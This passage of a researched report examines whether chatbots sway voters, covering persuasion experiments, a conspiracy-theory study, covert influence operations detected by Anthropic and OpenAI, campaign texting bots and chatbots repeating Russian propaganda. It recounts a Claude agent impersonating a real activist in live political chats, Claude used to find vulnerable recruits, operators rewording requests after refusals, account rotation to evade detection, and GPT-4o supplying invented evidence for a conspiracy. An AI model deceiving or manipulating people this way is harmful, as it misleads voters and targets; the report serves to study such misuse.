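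The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most petition signatures. Giving facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies raised it most, by 23.7 points. Most of the chatbots' effect on signing was among people who already supported the cause. This suggests chatbots might be more useful for getting supporters to vote than for converting opponents, but signing a petition is much easier than voting, and the experiments didn't measure turnout.

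If dense information matters less for getting people to act, having to write at human speed might weaken a disguised bot's persuasiveness less when it asks for a signature than when it argues about policy. Nobody has tested this, because the petition chatbots didn't have to write at that speed.

### Towards extremist views

Most of these experiments dealt with mainstream questions such as the minimum wage. Few have tested whether chatbots can move people towards the extremist views that worried Neudert, and the closest evidence is about conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against it.

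A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised participants' belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory, and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. The standard version raised belief by 11.9 points. One participant's confidence that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 per cent after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10 per cent after a second conversation corrected the false claims. Such corrections generally left people less convinced than they had been before the first conversation.

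Some safeguards limited or reversed the rise in belief. When instructed to use only accurate arguments, GPT-4o raised belief in the theory by just 4.6 points. Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief by 16 to 23 points, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points.

Costello and colleagues chose undecided people, so their results may not apply to firm sceptics or committed believers. Believing a conspiracy theory is different from joining an extremist movement, and even people whom the chatbots had made more convinced were not much more willing to post in support of the theory. Because the researchers corrected the false claims straight away, they couldn't measure how long the new beliefs would have lasted.

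The experiments also bear on Neudert's prediction that bots would seek out susceptible people. The gap between the effects of arguing for and against a theory was 17.5 points for the quarter of participants hardest to persuade and 39.1 points for the easiest quarter. People who trusted AI were easier to persuade, and frequent users of AI were harder. Party, age, race and religiosity made no reliable difference, so a propagandist with an ordinary list of voters would struggle to pick out the susceptible ones.

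## How chatbots have been used on voters and in propaganda

By 2026 propagandists were using LLMs regularly, but mostly to write posts and articles rather than to talk to people. The chatbots that talked to many voters either belonged to election campaigns or were general assistants, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, that voters chose to consult.

### Covert operations

Most of the evidence on covert use comes from AI companies. It is unusually direct because the companies can look at what a suspicious user asked their models to do. But they choose which cases to publish, and they can't see what the same user does with someone else's model.

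One operation in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) comes close to what Neudert described. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group. The operators cloned a real activist's Telegram account and told an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude model that it was now that person. The agent read about 8,400 of his posts to copy his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not know AI was involved.

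The operators also analysed nearly 52,000 messages from these conversations to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. They sorted other targets by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history, which Anthropic thinks was probably meant to help them tailor messages.

Two parts of Neudert's warning, disguise and private approach, therefore came true together in at least one real operation. The operators impersonated someone the targets already knew, so they didn't have to get strangers to reply. But the known conversations involved a small circle of people rather than an electorate, and Anthropic has no evidence on whether any of them changed their minds.

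Anthropic put the operation in Category Two of the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six and measures how far content spreads across platforms and audiences. The scale suits posts better than conversations, because a bot that privately won over thousands of voters could still get a low rating if nothing it wrote spread.

Another of Anthropic's cases suggests how a bot might find susceptible people. A user aligned with the Chinese government had Claude search messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups for people in Syria who might be vulnerable because of money trouble, separation from their families or disillusionment. Claude then drafted messages to them in the local Arabic dialect and translated their replies as they came in. The user wanted to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters, not to change votes, and a person directed the conversations. But a propagandist with access to private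 groups could use the same method.

Fraudsters have automated more of the conversation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency, probably run from Cambodia, that used a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot passed its targets on to human scammers, who also used ChatGPT. The targets had clicked on an advertisement, so the chatbot didn't have to approach them.

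The evidence of harassment is stronger. OpenAI also banned a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement, who had asked the model to polish status reports on "cyber special operations" against dissidents and other critics. According to these reports, operators provoked the dissident Hui Bo into arguments on X, then filed thousands of complaints that his replies broke the rules. They also created dozens of accounts imitating his. They used more than 50 fake accounts against a pro-Taiwan account, posting hostile comments, sending terrorist images privately and filing false reports.

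This closely matches Neudert's prediction. OpenAI confirmed that X had restricted Hui's account by November 2025, but did not confirm that the complaints were the reason. OpenAI also found many of the imitation accounts.

However, conversational bots did not do most of this work. The user claimed that 300 people worked on such operations in one province alone, and mentioned AI mainly for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing content. The user relied on ChatGPT itself largely for editing. The case supports Harassment, which did not depend on better chatbots.

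Few people saw the results. In one update, the user counted more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 had received more than 300 shares or comments. Harassment needs a smaller audience than persuasion, since only the victim has to see an insult. The user reported that some dissidents had posted less or given up altogether. OpenAI couldn't verify this, and an official reporting on their own unit's work has reason to exaggerate.

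In Malaysia, a commercial operation combined the old kind of bot with detailed voter data. Anthropic traced it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul. The operators used Claude to build a platform that profiled voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies from census data and millions of voter records. The platform also controlled about 1,000 fake accounts on X, and Anthropic saw a request for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account. The operation targeted voters by constituency, which is cruder than tailoring messages to individuals, and exploited tensions over race, religion and royalty. Anthropic reports no conversations with voters and no sign that the material reached real communities.

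### Who supplies the tools

Propagandists now get AI models in both of the ways that Neudert described in 2018. In Bangladesh, one person wrote a program that used Claude's API to generate fake news in Bengali, and rotated through 29 accounts to avoid limits and detection. A Chinese user reported that teams had tried DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download and run on their own machines.

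A company that offers a model through an API can monitor its use, refuse requests and ban the customer, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in these cases, but it has no such control over a downloaded model. Neudert did not discuss this important difference. She described companies as supplying propagandists "unwittingly", which is no longer true of those that regularly publish accounts of how propagandists misuse their products.

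In two cases, a chatbot's refusals denied operators some help but did not end the operation. In October 2025, ChatGPT declined to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. About two weeks later, the same user returned with a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. In the Malaysian case, Claude turned down several requests, including one it had identified as political defamation, but the operators reworded their requests and kept building.

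### Campaign chatbots

Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a chatbot calling itself a "virtual assistant" texted more than 1.1 million people, offering to answer questions about the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. Defend Our Courts, a group supporting Taylor, ran the chatbot with the software company Convos and aimed it at voters identified as undecided. More than 10,000 people replied, the group said in Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026).

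The bot approached people privately, as Neudert predicted (see "Private approach"), but it did not disguise itself. The reply rate was just over 0.9 per cent, and the 10,000 people who replied may include some who only asked it to stop.

Vector Political, another company that sells AI texting, has given figures that look much better. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) quotes Marty Santalucia, a partner at the company, as saying that 5 to 10 per cent of people respond. But he also said that the company had sent 2.5 million texts that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or only about one conversation for every 100 texts.

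Both of Santalucia's figures can be right if the company sends each person several texts. At a response rate of 5 to 10 per cent, it would have contacted between 200,000 and 600,000 people and sent each of them roughly 4 to 12 messages. The message total may also include the bot's own replies in long conversations. Vector's higher rate is per person and its lower one is per message, so its results may not be much better than Wisconsin's. Santalucia added that 10 to 20 per cent of those who respond exchange ten or more texts, which would be 2,000 to 6,000 people across all of the company's campaigns.

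Taylor won by 20 points, according to WisPolitics, and a rough calculation shows that the chatbot can't have decided the race. Suppose that one in ten of the people who replied switched to Taylor because of the conversation. That is probably a high estimate, since it is about the share who named a different choice after the Canadian and Polish experiments, where researchers paid people to take part. Taylor would have gained 1,000 voters, and if all of them would otherwise have voted for her opponent, her margin would have grown by 2,000 votes.

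A 20-point lead is 200,000 votes for every million cast. On a turnout of one million, the chatbot would therefore account for 1 per cent of the margin, and less on a higher turnout. Even if it had converted everyone who replied, it would have added only 20,000 votes.

The calculation leaves out the about one million people who received the text and didn't answer. Some may have read it and been reminded to vote, but an ordinary campaign text could have done that too. Under the calculation's assumptions, the bot could have changed the result of an election decided by fewer than 2,000 votes.

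Campaigns used the technology more widely in the midterms that November. Javaid reported that Convos had worked with ten campaigns in 2025, was aiming for more than 100 in 2026, and had reached about half that number by July. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, called himself "personally pretty against AI" but was using chatbots to text voters. Such bots run on LLMs loaded with campaign-approved material. They can hold thousands of conversations a day, and they record what each voter cares about, so a campaign can learn something useful even from people it fails to persuade.

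It is hard to say how many campaigns used them. Santalucia told Javaid that clients are reluctant to go public, partly because they don't know how voters will react.

Campaigns in California and North Dakota must tell people in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant, and New Jersey was considering a disclosure rule in July 2026. Federal regulators outlawed robocalls with AI-generated voices in 2024, after someone used a fake Joe Biden voice to tell people in New Hampshire to skip the state's primary. That ban doesn't cover texts.

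Disclosure rules deal with Disguise, but they may do little about Persuasion, because people in the experiments changed their views even though they knew they were talking to an AI. A label also doesn't tell voters who is behind the bot. Stefanie Party, a voter in Cleveland who gets up to five political texts a day, told Javaid that even if an AI offered good information, she would have no idea "who's on the other side of that". A covert operator who is already impersonating people is also unlikely to obey a labelling law.

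### When voters ask the chatbot

Neudert imagined bots that seek out voters, and did not foresee that voters would start conversations with general chatbots made by technology companies. About a quarter of American adults use chatbots daily, according to ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), although only a small proportion of voters knowingly turn to them for political information.

Some people go further and ask chatbots for voting advice. Erikson (2026) reports in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly* that nearly 5 per cent of British voters had used a chatbot to help them decide before the local elections of May 2026, and that one in ten Dutch citizens planned to do so before their parliamentary election in October 2025. Both shares are well above the response that Taylor's supporters got in Wisconsin, where they had to text voters first.

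Propaganda can get into chatbots' answers. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, someone posted a video falsely accusing James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. The video was probably AI-generated, and more than 850,000 people viewed it in a day before X suspended the account. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, connected it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for fake whistleblower videos.

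By the next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the false claim to people who asked about it. NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, discovered this. The day before the vote, Jessica Brandt, a former American intelligence official, analysed it in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. AI Overview cited sources that did not mention the matter.

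Brandt blames a "data void". When a claim is new, there may be no reliable reporting on it yet, so a chatbot that searches the web finds little except the claim. Search engines have had the same problem for years. Brandt thinks chatbots make it worse, because people see an answer rather than a stranger's post. She doubts that Storm-1516 was deliberately targeting chatbots, but it may have benefited from them.

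The case doesn't show how many Texans heard the claim from a chatbot. NewsGuard asked the chatbots about the accusation directly, and a voter who did the same had probably already heard it. The chatbots' mistake could still have mattered for people checking whether the story was true.

Chatbots usually do better than this with known propaganda. When reporters tested chatbots on false narratives for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, told the reporters that the fair comparison is with search engines, which were never perfectly useful or neutral either.

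Chatbots also have trouble with ordinary questions about elections. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news and found at least one factual error in nearly 36 per cent of the answers on elections. That measure gives a small slip in a long answer the same weight as a wrong polling date. The States United Democracy Center tested ChatGPT and Google's AI on common questions from voters and found that they directed people to their state's official election website less than half the time.

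The companies have tried to fix this. By 20 October, OpenAI had added to ChatGPT information from the organisation Democracy Works on registration, deadlines and polling places, as it announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026).

Random errors could stop someone from voting, but a consistent slant would be more likely to affect a result because it favours one side. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that current tools probably benefit candidates who are more vocal. If that's right, chatbots may give some candidates a small advantage even when no propagandist is involved. He also said that a year earlier he would have told voters to rely on an internet search instead, but that the tools had become increasingly accurate.

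### Whether chatbots have swayed an election

No case described here shows that a chatbot changed the result of an election. In 2025 the communication researchers Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argued that people had overestimated AI's influence on the 2024 elections. They said that persuading large numbers of voters is very hard with any technology, because votes depend on many things besides the latest message and cheaper propaganda still has to compete for attention.

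The companies' findings since then mostly support them. OpenAI traced seven posts on X to a single prompt by a user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, and found six of them online. The most popular had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. The size of the audience therefore probably mattered far more than the writing.

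OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that two Chinese operations attacking American technology and trade policy, one by posing as ordinary Americans, also attracted little or no visible engagement. Anthropic found that propaganda reached the most real people when state media broadcast it, as in the Central African Republic, where a Russian operator used Claude to write for a radio station. LLMs have made propaganda easier to write, but the main obstacle was reaching an audience.

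These cases are weaker evidence about private conversations. Investigators can count public posts, but a private chat may be visible only to the participants, the messaging service and the company that runs the model. If the operator runs a downloaded model on an encrypted service, the participants may be the only ones who can read the chat. Chatbots have also become more persuasive since 2024, so a weak effect in that year's elections doesn't rule out a stronger one later.

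But a covert bot would still have to get people to reply. If strangers answered it at the rate that Wisconsin's voters did, its operator would have to contact about a million people to start 10,000 conversations. Some of them would probably complain or post screenshots, so an operation large enough to swing anything but a very close election would be hard to hide. Impersonating friends or joining existing groups might get more replies, but it takes more work for each target.

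Evidence on whether chatbots changed any votes in the November 2026 midterms is still hard to find a month later. Campaigns could collect it fairly easily by having a chatbot text a randomly chosen half of their list, sending the other half an ordinary message, and comparing the two groups' turnout in public voting records. They would need a survey to learn whom people voted for. Since many of the companies' clients don't want to admit to using chatbots, they may keep the results to themselves.
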